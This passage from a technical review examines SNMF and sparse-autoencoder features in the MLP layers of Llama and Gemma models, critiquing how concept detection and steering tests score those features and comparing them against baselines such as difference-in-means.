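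The threshold is low enough that many moderately sized groups count as "dense". A feature with equal weights on 29 neurons has 34% of its total weight in the top ten, so it is dense even though it uses only 1.4% of the layer. An SNMF feature with 143 equal weights would have 7% in the top ten. Most SNMF features could therefore be dense by Nanda's measure, so the measurement doesn't directly contradict the 1% limit. But it is evidence against the idea that most features consist of a handful of neurons.

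Nanda also could not rule out that the true features are sparser and that the SAEs added noise to them. One possible source of noise is the activation patterns that the output projection maps to zero. They made up three quarters of the dimensions in Nanda's layer, and the SAEs used a substantial part of their weights for them. Nanda suggested training on MLP outputs to avoid this.

SNMF has the same problem, because it is fitted to reproduce all the activations in $A$, including patterns with no effect on the output. It also weights neurons with large activations most heavily. A 10% error on a neuron whose typical activation is 5 adds 100 times as much to the squared error as a 10% error on one whose typical activation is 0.5. The second neuron might have a longer output vector and affect the model's output just as much, but the winner-take-all step is more likely to delete it.

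### Larger dictionaries and broader text

With $k = 400$, SNMF describes a layer of 14,336 neurons with fewer than 3% as many features as neurons. So few features can't be a full inventory of what the layer represents, or show whether it has more features than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Shafran and colleagues list as a limitation that their benchmarks used fewer than 500 features, and say that larger values of $k$ would take more engineering.

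More features also require more text. If $k$ equals the number of tokens, SNMF without a sparsity limit can set $Z = A$ and give every token its own feature, which reconstructs the data perfectly but explains nothing. With 4,000 tokens and 400 features, each feature has only ten tokens on average. A dictionary of 32,768 features would need far more than 4,000 tokens just to avoid this trivial solution.

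For a million tokens, still far fewer than the billions that SAEs use, storing $A$ for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 57 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and storing $Y$ would take another 131 gigabytes. The algorithm would have to go through both matrices thousands of times. Shafran and colleagues point to earlier work on factorising large datasets piece by piece, which might avoid this problem, but they did not try it.

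The choice of text affects the features as well as their number. SNMF receives no labels, but the researchers chose 20 concepts and had a language model write about them, so features for other subjects had little chance of appearing. The factorisation also cannot separate features that always occur together at the same relative strength. If every token in the example were like token 4, with both features equally strong, the data would contain only their sum, (2, 2, 3, −1), and the method would treat it as one feature. Carefully chosen sentences make such overlaps more likely, because each concept appears in the same kind of context every time.

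Suslik and colleagues later used more natural text. To erase a concept such as Harry Potter, they took 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about it and 300 from the rest of English Wikipedia. They factorised each layer separately, with 100 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B-it and 200 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Gemma, one feature in layer 1 had some of its largest coefficients on "Ministry", "Sorting", "Chamber" and "owls", and one in layer 0 responded only to the word "that".

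The researchers then removed the features related to each concept from the MLP weights. Across 18 concepts, Llama then averaged 43.8% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concept, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 36.9% with CRISP, a method based on SAE features, and 22.8% with RMU, which retrains the model to scramble its representations of the concept. Editing the token embeddings as well lowered the SNMF result to 29.1%, so some of the remaining knowledge was outside the MLP layers. The experiment shows that SNMF can find useful features in ordinary text, but its dictionaries were no larger than before and half of its sentences were still about one chosen concept. Barez and colleagues consider SNMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and note that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

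## Linking each feature to the inputs that activate it

SNMF doesn't label the groups of neurons it finds, so a researcher still has to work out what each group responds to. The researcher can start by sorting a feature's row in the coefficient matrix $Y$ to find the tokens where the feature is strongest.

Shafran and colleagues give three examples from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Feature | Some of the phrases with the highest coefficients |
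|---|---|
| The word "resonate" | "innovation that resonates", "would resonate more strongly" |
| Implementing or establishing | "the police enacted curfews", "establishing a coherent code" |
| Historical documentation | "historical narratives preserved by the ancients", "texts found in the dusty archives" |

The first feature activates on different forms of one word, the second on several verbs with similar meanings, and the third on phrases that describe the same subject in quite different words.

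The size of the coefficients also shows how concentrated a feature is on a few tokens. Each row of $Y$ has length one, so its squared coefficients add up to 1. A feature that is equally strong on four tokens and absent from the rest has a coefficient of 0.5 on each of the four. A feature spread evenly over 400 tokens has coefficients of 0.05.

Shafran and colleagues describe $Y$ as a record of which tokens contributed to creating a feature. This is only approximately true. In the earlier example with four tokens, the least-squares formula makes the first feature a weighted sum of the columns of $A$:

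$$z_1 = \frac{2A_1 + 4A_2 - A_3 + A_4}{11}$$

Tokens 1 and 4 both have a coefficient of 1 for this feature, but token 1 counts twice as much because token 4 also contains the second feature. Token 3 has a coefficient of 0 but still affects the result, because subtracting it helps remove the second feature's neurons. The row lists the tokens on which the feature is present. A researcher needs this list to name the feature, but it isn't enough to fully explain how the feature was formed.

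### Top examples from a sparse autoencoder

Running the 200 sentences through an SAE's encoder and sorting the results produces the same kind of list. Shafran and colleagues did this to name the features of the small SAEs they trained for comparison.

SNMF still has two practical advantages. The tokens in its list come from the text that determined the feature, whereas SAE training normally doesn't record which tokens shaped which feature. The list also requires no extra computation, because the factorisation has already computed $Y$. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that collecting top examples for all the MLP features in Gemma-2-2B takes about $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations.

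But that estimate is for 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, while the SNMF dataset has roughly 4,000 tokens. If whales are the only sea animals in its 200 sentences, a feature for sea animals will look like a feature for whales. Researchers are more likely to notice such a mistake if they search more text, and an SAE's encoder makes it easy to search a great deal of it.

### Scoring new text

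To score sentences outside $A$, a researcher can repeat the update for $Y$ with $Z$ fixed, but Shafran and colleagues use the quicker cosine similarity. They prefer it to projection because of how projection depends on length. The projection of a token's activation vector $x$ onto a feature $z$ is proportional to

$$z \cdot x = \lVert z \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If one sentence's activation vectors are three times as long as another's, its projections are three times as large even when the angles are the same. Dividing one projection by another cancels the length of $z$ but not the lengths of the activation vectors. In Shafran and colleagues' tests each feature has its own set of sentences, so these lengths could distort the comparison. Cosine similarity removes them.

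The similarities are often low. If the 143 neurons in a feature account for 4% of the squared length of a token's activation vector, the cosine similarity cannot exceed √0.04 = 0.2, even if those neurons are active in exactly the right proportions. A value of 0.2 may therefore be a perfect match, so the similarities are useful mainly for comparing inputs. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on how strongly the layer responds overall, so a token that barely activates the feature's neurons can score as high as one that activates them strongly.

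### Names based on inputs

Shafran and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to name each feature from its list of top tokens. They give the model the tokens, their coefficients and the surrounding words, and instruct it to ignore examples after a sharp drop in the coefficients. The model must first look for a connection between the tokens alone, and may consider the surrounding words only if it finds none. It must then describe the most obvious connection in one sentence.

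These instructions favour names that describe individual words. If a feature activated strongly on "resonate" in advertisements but not in physics textbooks, all its top tokens would be forms of "resonate", and nothing in that list would indicate advertising to the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ask whether automatic descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's SAE features hide this kind of dependence on context. They also found it difficult to distinguish features with similar themes.

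### Names based on outputs

A feature can also get its name from the words it makes more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the simplest version VocabProj. It applies the vocabulary projection that Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used on single neurons. For an SNMF feature, it computes

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_V z)$$

Here LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step and $W_U$ is the vocabulary matrix. A language model writes the description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. A second version, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change the most.

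A feature's inputs and outputs can give different impressions of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that was active mainly in sentences about business and finance but promoted words about war. Together, the sentences and words suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested the descriptions in two ways. A description passed the input test if new sentences based on it activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. It passed the output test if a judge model could use it to pick out the text that the model wrote with that feature amplified, from among three sets of texts. Random guessing would pass the output test a third of the time. These are the results for SAE features from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B:

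| Basis of the description | Passed input test | Passed output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All three, with one description of the combined data | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| All three, with separate descriptions joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

The margins of error are about three percentage points. Activating examples did far better than VocabProj on the input test, and VocabProj had no advantage on the output test. VocabProj did better on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, where it passed the output test for 56.5% of features, compared with 49.2% for activating examples.

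VocabProj also did worse on the output test in early layers and improved in later ones. A likely reason is that it skips the layers between the feature and the output. Those layers can transform a direction from an early layer, while a direction from the last few layers reaches the vocabulary nearly unchanged. Shafran and colleagues follow this pattern in their steering tests, naming early-layer features from their inputs and later ones from the vocabulary projection. For the detection test below, they name SNMF features from $Y$ in every layer.

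Output-based names can also help when a feature has no known activating examples. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of features never activated on the text Neuronpedia searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the two output-based methods to write prompts for a sample of these features. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features from the residual stream but only 9.1% of those from MLP layers.

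### The concept detection test

A name is useful only if it applies to text that played no part in choosing it. To test this, Shafran and colleagues had a language model write ten sentences for each name, five that should activate the feature and five neutral ones on unrelated subjects. They recorded the highest cosine similarity among the tokens of each sentence and averaged these maxima over each group of five. The concept detection score is

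$$S_{CD} = \log\frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}$$

If the averages are 0.24 and 0.04, the ratio is 6 and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.79. A score of zero means the feature matches both groups equally well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used five sentences of each kind in their input test, but they recorded only which average was higher.

More than 75% of SNMF features had positive scores. If the names were unrelated to the features, we would expect about half to be positive, so most of the names contain some information about their features. The amount varies greatly between layers. The table converts the scores for Llama-3.1-8B with 100 features per layer back into ratios, assuming natural logarithms.

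| Layer | Mean score | Ratio | Ratio one standard deviation below and above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 19.9 | 4.2 to 94 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 1.3 to 21 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 2.2 | 0.9 to 5.8 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 10.5 | 2.0 to 56 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 6.6 | 1.2 to 37 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

In layer 0, a typical feature matches sentences that fit its name about 20 times as closely as it matches neutral ones, but in layer 31, the last layer, the ratio is only 1.6.

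Shafran and colleagues suggest that layer 0 scores well because its activations have passed through less attention and therefore mix fewer concepts. The test may also favour this layer. Its features often respond to particular words, which the naming prompt is designed to find, and a sentence written to illustrate a word will almost certainly contain it. The test may put the last layer at a disadvantage, because its neurons mostly affect the next word, and a name based on the words that activate them may miss what they have in common.

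### Comparison with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues first compared SNMF features with features from the public Llama Scope and Gemma Scope SAEs for MLP outputs. They took 100 random SAE features from each layer, with names from Neuronpedia. SNMF features generally scored about as well or better.

This result doesn't tell us much about which method finds better features. The names came from different procedures, and a vague Neuronpedia name lowers the score of even a very specific feature. The training data also differed. The SNMF features came from sentences that a language model wrote to illustrate concepts, whereas the public SAEs were trained on ordinary text, and the test sentences were of the same kind as the SNMF sentences.

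The researchers also scored SAE features by cosine similarity instead of using the SAE's encoder. This choice is understandable because the encoder sets most features to exactly zero on most tokens, which would often have made the neutral average zero and the ratio infinite. But it means the test compares the methods' directions and ignores part of what an SAE learns.

The second comparison removes several of these differences by using the 100-feature SAEs trained on the SNMF data, with feature names from the same prompt. SNMF scored higher than these SAEs.

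The hard part of training these SAEs was finding the right level of sparsity. Half of the 252 SAEs allowed only 3, 5 or 10 active features per token, and the other half penalised the sum of the feature strengths. Each was trained on the data 500 times. The researchers chose among the 2,520 saved versions by measuring, on 80 new sentences, how many features were active and how much the model's predictions changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations. For Gemma, preferring sparse SAEs led to many dead features, so they used only the change in predictions.

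Neither criterion measures interpretability, so another saved version might have had a higher detection score. Still, the result suggests that SNMF works better than an SAE when a researcher has only a few hundred sentences.

### Names that are too narrow

The concept detection score can't distinguish a correct name from one that is too narrow. Suppose a feature has a similarity of 0.5 with any sentence about dogs and 0.05 with everything else. The correct name, "dogs", gets a score of ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 2.30. If the name is "poodles", all five activating sentences are about dogs, so the score is again 2.30. If the name is "animals" and two of the five sentences are about dogs, the average falls to 0.23 and the score to 1.53, which is still clearly positive.

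Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for this kind of problem. They started with the correct concept for a unit, such as a neuron, and labels showing which inputs contained it. They then either removed half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added an equal number of wrong ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

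One measure was the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept, which is closely related to $S_{CD}$. This difference fell in 99.3% of cases when the concept was too broad but in only 59.8% when it was too narrow. Only five measures passed both tests, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines how often a description wrongly predicts activation with how often it fails to predict it. Oikarinen and colleagues add that any test on generated inputs tends to favour narrow descriptions, because the generated examples never cover everything that activates the unit.

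This is a serious gap for a method meant to deal with polysemantic neurons. If a feature responds to both dogs and tax law but is named only for dogs, the neutral sentences are unlikely to be about tax law, so the feature will probably pass the test.

### Small and neutral averages

Dividing by the neutral average makes the score unstable when that average is close to zero. With an activating average of 0.20, lowering the neutral average from 0.02 to 0.005 raises the score from 2.30 to 3.69, although the difference between the two averages hardly changes. A few features with tiny neutral averages can therefore raise the mean score for a layer. Neuron weights can be negative, so an average can fall below zero, and then the logarithm may be undefined.

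*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses a more stable measure. It compares every activating sentence with every neutral one and counts how often the activating sentence scores higher. With five of each, there are 25 pairs. If the activating sentence scores higher in 20 of them, the result is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The measure ranges from 0 to 1, however small the activations are.

They also object to neutral sentences written by a language model. Asking a model to avoid a subject may influence what it writes, just as asking people not to think of pink elephants makes them do so. Shafran and colleagues do tell the model to avoid any word related to the feature and to choose a completely different subject. Puri and colleagues take their neutral examples from ordinary text instead. This is also a harder test, because ordinary text can contain things similar to the concept that don't match it.

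*FADE* also measures purity by checking whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly all contain the concept in its description. If a feature described as representing dogs also activates strongly on tax law, this measure can detect the problem, provided that tax law appears in the text. When Puri and colleagues applied their measures to existing descriptions, they found that SAE features were harder to describe accurately than MLP neurons.

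### Misleading top examples

The sentences at the top of a list can share a pattern that is a poor guide to what the feature represents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of BERT's final layer. In questions from Quora, coordinate 221 seemed to respond to the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia it seemed to respond to historical events, and in novels to people taking out objects such as documents and business cards.

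Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 patterns for each coordinate across four collections of text. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of lists of random sentences. The researchers attribute this partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. As a result, the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be similar to one another, even if the direction has no meaning.

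This matters particularly for SNMF because its dataset has 20 concepts with ten sentences each. Any direction that happens to pick out the sentences for one concept will have a coherent list of top tokens. Testing the names on new sentences helps, but the concept detection comparison did not include random directions, which would show how high a meaningless feature can score.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked GPT-4's descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, taken from the best-described 0.6%. Only 64% of the sentences that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the description. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. The original GPT-4 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new scores, so they did not indicate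 which of these 300 descriptions were accurate.

The GPT-4 scores were misleading because each depended on only ten texts, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance of finding one among five random texts is about 0.05%, so the mistake almost never affects the score. The concept detection test avoids this problem because it uses sentences generated from the description, some of which would probably mention 2001. But the score is an average over five sentences, so a description that is only partly right can still score well.

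### Similar text and random models

A feature may do badly on new sentences because its name is wrong or because the feature itself is unreliable. To distinguish these causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test features without using their names in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show a language model 15 texts that activate an SAE feature, ask for ten similar ones and count how many activate it. Among 1,347 features that had scored well on a standard interpretability test, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. In a sample of new texts that did not activate the feature, people judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the originals, almost the same as the 83% for texts that did activate it.

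In early trials, Tian and colleagues also included the automatic description, but the new texts then activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. The same procedure would work for SNMF, with the top contexts from $Y$ as the examples. It would show how many of the low scores in layer 31 are due to poor names.

SNMF does avoid one known cause of unreliable features, because it doesn't limit the number of features per token and cosine similarity has no cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest features on each token. Suppose $k$ is 32 and a feature ranks 31st. If replacing a word with a synonym strengthens two other features just enough to overtake it, the feature drops to 33rd and its activation becomes zero, although the meaning has not changed. The study found that this happens systematically,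 and mostly to rare features.

A high score may not even show that the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the automatic descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. A random model still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for single tokens in it. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the scores did not reflect this.

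Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline. Shafran and colleagues did not include one. It would be most useful for layer 0, where SNMF scored highest and a feature for a single word requires the least learned computation.

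## Testing features by steering the model's output

A feature can pass every detection test and still have no effect on the model's output. The concept detection score measures only whether a group of neurons becomes active on the right sentences. The direction that the neurons write to the residual stream may have no effect on later layers, or the neurons' contributions may cancel. In the earlier toy layer with three neurons, the pattern (1, 1, −1) added nothing to the residual stream. If a gated layer with the same output directions produced that pattern whenever a text mentioned coffee, a feature with those weights would detect coffee, but strengthening it wouldn't change the model's output.

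Ronge and colleagues therefore adopt a criterion with two parts, which they take from the philosopher Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Steering tests the effect of manipulation. To steer with a group of neurons $z$, a researcher replaces the layer's activations $a$ with $a + \alpha z$ while the model writes. The layer's output then changes by

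$$W_V(a + \alpha z) - W_V a = \alpha W_V z = \alpha f$$

so the researcher is adding $\alpha$ times the feature's direction to the residual stream.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Ronge and colleagues amplified an SAE feature for coffee in layer 18, which changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Steering can also show that a feature is mislabeled. Neuronpedia describes a feature in layer 29 as "references to coffee", but it activates on the letters "coff" in general. When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". But they found steering fragile. It worked best in the middle layers, often produced chaotic text in early ones, and had little effect in late ones.

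Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses a direction. Adding the vocabulary vector for "coffee" to the last layer's output makes that word more likely, even if no neuron writes that vector. SNMF features are less open to this objection because the algorithm fits them to activation patterns that occur when the model processes real text. But steering may still amplify these patterns far beyond their usual strength.

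### Simple baselines and sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts. It used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were automatic labels of SAE features from Neuronpedia, so each came with an SAE feature that supposedly represented it.

One of the simple baselines was difference-in-means. It takes texts with and without a concept, averages the model's vectors over each set and subtracts:

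$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ contains the vectors for every token in the texts with the concept, and $H^-$ contains those for the other texts. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). Subtracting the averages cancels what the two sets share, but the direction still includes any other differences between them. If the coffee texts mention mornings more often, the coffee direction will include some of the direction for mornings. Wu and colleagues used 72 texts of each kind per concept.

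To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions for each concept and tried 14 steering strengths. A language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent its English was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

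| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, labelled feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, best detector | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. LoRA finetunes the model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction that is trained for both detection and steering. All three steered far better than the SAEs. Difference-in-means also steered better than the SAEs, but by a smaller margin.

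The table also shows that a method's detection score is a poor guide to how well it steers. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering became slightly worse.

### Choosing features that steer

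Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench steered with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activated on "primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promoted "hair", and at a suitable strength it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

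The test for output features projects each feature onto the vocabulary and takes its 20 top tokens. It then amplifies the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measures how much the highest-ranked of these tokens gains in probability and rank. This output score was 0.808 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature. High scores were rare in the first half of the model and common in the last third.

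They then repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and left out features with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

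Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but part of it came from rerunning the test. At layer 31, the rerun alone raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and removing features then raised it to 0.470. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the first increase. Filtering also removes some concepts from the SAE score, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting include all 500 concepts. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that a quick test can find them, but not that an SAE has a good steering feature for any given concept.

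Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each one's interpretability score with its steering score. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by output score. Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability was no longer distinguishable from zero. However, they tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

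The features' labels may have been a bigger problem than the features themselves. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", its label became "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. On several sites, the scores came close to LoRA's score in AxBench, though prompting still did better. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the tags were probably easier concepts to steer towards. But the gap between SAEs and prompting nearly closed on the concept score, which easier concepts alone don't explain.

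### The SNMF test

Shafran and colleagues based their steering test on AxBench but changed several parts. They used base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which are not trained to follow instructions, so they left out the instruction score. Every completion began with "I think that".

They set the strength of steering by its effect on the model's predictions. A fixed multiplier would be hard to compare across features, because feature vectors differ in length and layers differ in sensitivity. KL divergence puts the changes on one scale. If $p$ is the model's normal probability for each next token and $q$ the probability with steering, it is

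$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Suppose the model assigns two tokens a probability of 50% each, and steering changes these to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. A feature with a weak effect needs a larger multiplier to reach 0.51 than one with a strong effect. Matching features by divergence ensures that they change the output by the same amount, but not that the changes are equally relevant, since swapping the two steered probabilities would give the same divergence.

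The researchers used seven target values. They also steered with each feature's negative, because some features may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. Sampling eight completions for each of the 14 settings gave 112 completions per feature. GPT-4o-mini scored them from 0 to 2 for concept expression, $c$, and fluency, $f$, and the combined score was the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2cf}{c + f}$$

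If a feature scores 2 for the concept but only 0.2 for fluency, the ordinary average is 1.1 and the harmonic mean is about 0.36, so a feature can't score well by making the model repeat one word. For each feature, the researchers reported the best of the 14 settings.

The steering test compared SNMF with the public SAEs and the small SAEs from the detection test, and with difference-in-means. Difference-in-means learned each direction from 72 activating and 72 neutral sentences, as in AxBench. A language model wrote the sentences from the descriptions of SNMF and SAE features, so difference-in-means covered both methods' concepts.

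### Results by layer

SNMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested in both models, and was often level with difference-in-means or above it. These are the combined scores for SNMF in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layer | Mean score (0 to 2) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Even the highest mean, 0.45, is low. If every completion scored either 0 or a perfect 2, about 22% would be perfect, even with each feature at its best setting. The large standard deviations show that a few features steer well and many hardly steer at all. With 100 features per layer, the standard error of each mean is about 0.03 or less, so chance differences between features could explain a gap of 0.05 between two methods but are unlikely to explain a large one.

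In early layers, concept scores were relatively high but fluency was poor. All later layers process what a researcher adds in layer 0, and a change large enough to introduce the concept often also ruins the text.

Shafran and colleagues think that difference-in-means suffers from noise, especially in early layers, where each token's vector mostly reflects the token itself. If only two of the 20 tokens in a coffee sentence relate to coffee, the other 18 make up 90% of the average, and subtracting the average of the neutral sentences cancels them only if those sentences contain similar words. SNMF doesn't average over whole sentences, so it can base a feature on the two relevant tokens. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by averaging only over the relevant tokens.

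Difference-in-means is also a fairly weak baseline. It averaged 0.239 in AxBench, well below ReFT-r1 and LoRA, and the SNMF comparison includes neither of those methods. Scores from AxBench and the SNMF comparison are not directly comparable because the models, prompts and scoring rules differ.

### Different features and different concepts

The public SAE features were a random sample from very large dictionaries, and many were probably rare or highly specific. Arad and colleagues found that about 60% of the residual-stream features they sampled from Gemma's SAEs had an output score below 0.01, so a random sample will include many that can't steer. A large dictionary may also split one concept across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to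 steer, and suggests including these split features too.

SNMF features came from text about 20 concepts that are easy to put into words, which should make the features easier for a judge to recognise. However, the researchers did not select the best features or choose the concepts by hand. The SAEs trained on the same sentences also did worse than SNMF, so the text alone can't explain SNMF's lead.

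Each unsupervised method was also scored on its own concepts, so its average depends partly on how easy those concepts are. Suppose two methods both score 0.6 on easy concepts and 0.1 on hard ones. If easy concepts make up 80% of one method's features and 20% of the other's, the methods average 0.50 and 0.20, although they are equally good on any given concept. Shafran and colleagues point out that unsupervised methods generally find different features, which makes it difficult to test them on a shared list of concepts. Their comparison between SNMF and difference-in-means is more informative in this respect, because difference-in-means learned from descriptions of SNMF's own features.

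The descriptions are also a problem in later layers, where they come from the tokens that a feature promotes. If a direction raises the probability of "coffee" and "espresso", its description will be about coffee, and amplifying the direction will produce text about coffee. In the last layer, the model does almost no further computation between the direction and the output, so the test mainly checks that the model can turn those tokens into fluent text. SAE features have the same problem, so it doesn't explain SNMF's lead, but it makes high scores in late layers less impressive.

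### Best settings and the judge

Keeping the best of 14 settings raises the scores, because some settings do well by luck. Suppose a useless feature has a 5% chance of scoring 1 on any completion and otherwise scores 0. Its true average is 0.05, but with eight completions per setting, the best of 14 settings would average about 0.21. The real rate of lucky scores may be much lower, and researchers could measure it by putting random directions through the same procedure. Every method goes through this selection, so it clearly inflates the absolute scores but less clearly favours SNMF. AxBench avoids most of this problem by choosing the steering strength on one set of instructions and scoring it on another. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is stricter and tests each steering method in one fixed configuration across all situations.

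Because the test keeps whichever sign works better, a feature can pass by producing the concept in its negative direction. SNMF coefficients are never negative, so the model uses a feature only in its positive direction, and a feature that passes this way normally suppresses the concept. Counting it as a success is reasonable for finding directions that control a concept, but not for showing that the neurons promote the concept when they fire together.

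Shafran and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its scores with human ratings on 50 examples. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, was 0.8. With 50 examples, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.67 and 0.88. The correlation also doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high overall, since adding half a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The sample was balanced, which tends to give a higher correlation than a sample of mostly failures.

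In a similar evaluation, Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that matched their concept but received a concept score of 0 from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. In a small trial, students tended to give some scores more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method. Random mistakes would mostly add noise to the comparison between SNMF and SAEs. A bias towards certain kinds of concept would be more serious, because the two methods have different concepts.

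### What a fairer test would hold fixed

A fairer test would start with one list of concepts chosen independently of the methods. Researchers would train each method on the same text and layer, then use the same labelled examples to pick one of its features for each concept. If a method had no suitable feature, that concept would count as a failure, so a method couldn't get a higher average by covering only easy concepts. Researchers would choose the steering strength and sign on some prompts and report the score on others. They would also need random directions as a baseline and more than one opening phrase, because the effect of steering depends on context.

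Fitting SNMF to much more data is already practical. In their work on vision models, Bağcı and colleagues fitted it to 400,000 tokens, about 100 times as many as the steering experiment used. They chose its settings by balancing reconstruction against sparsity, as they did for the SAEs, but they penalised large coefficients instead of limiting the size of each group.

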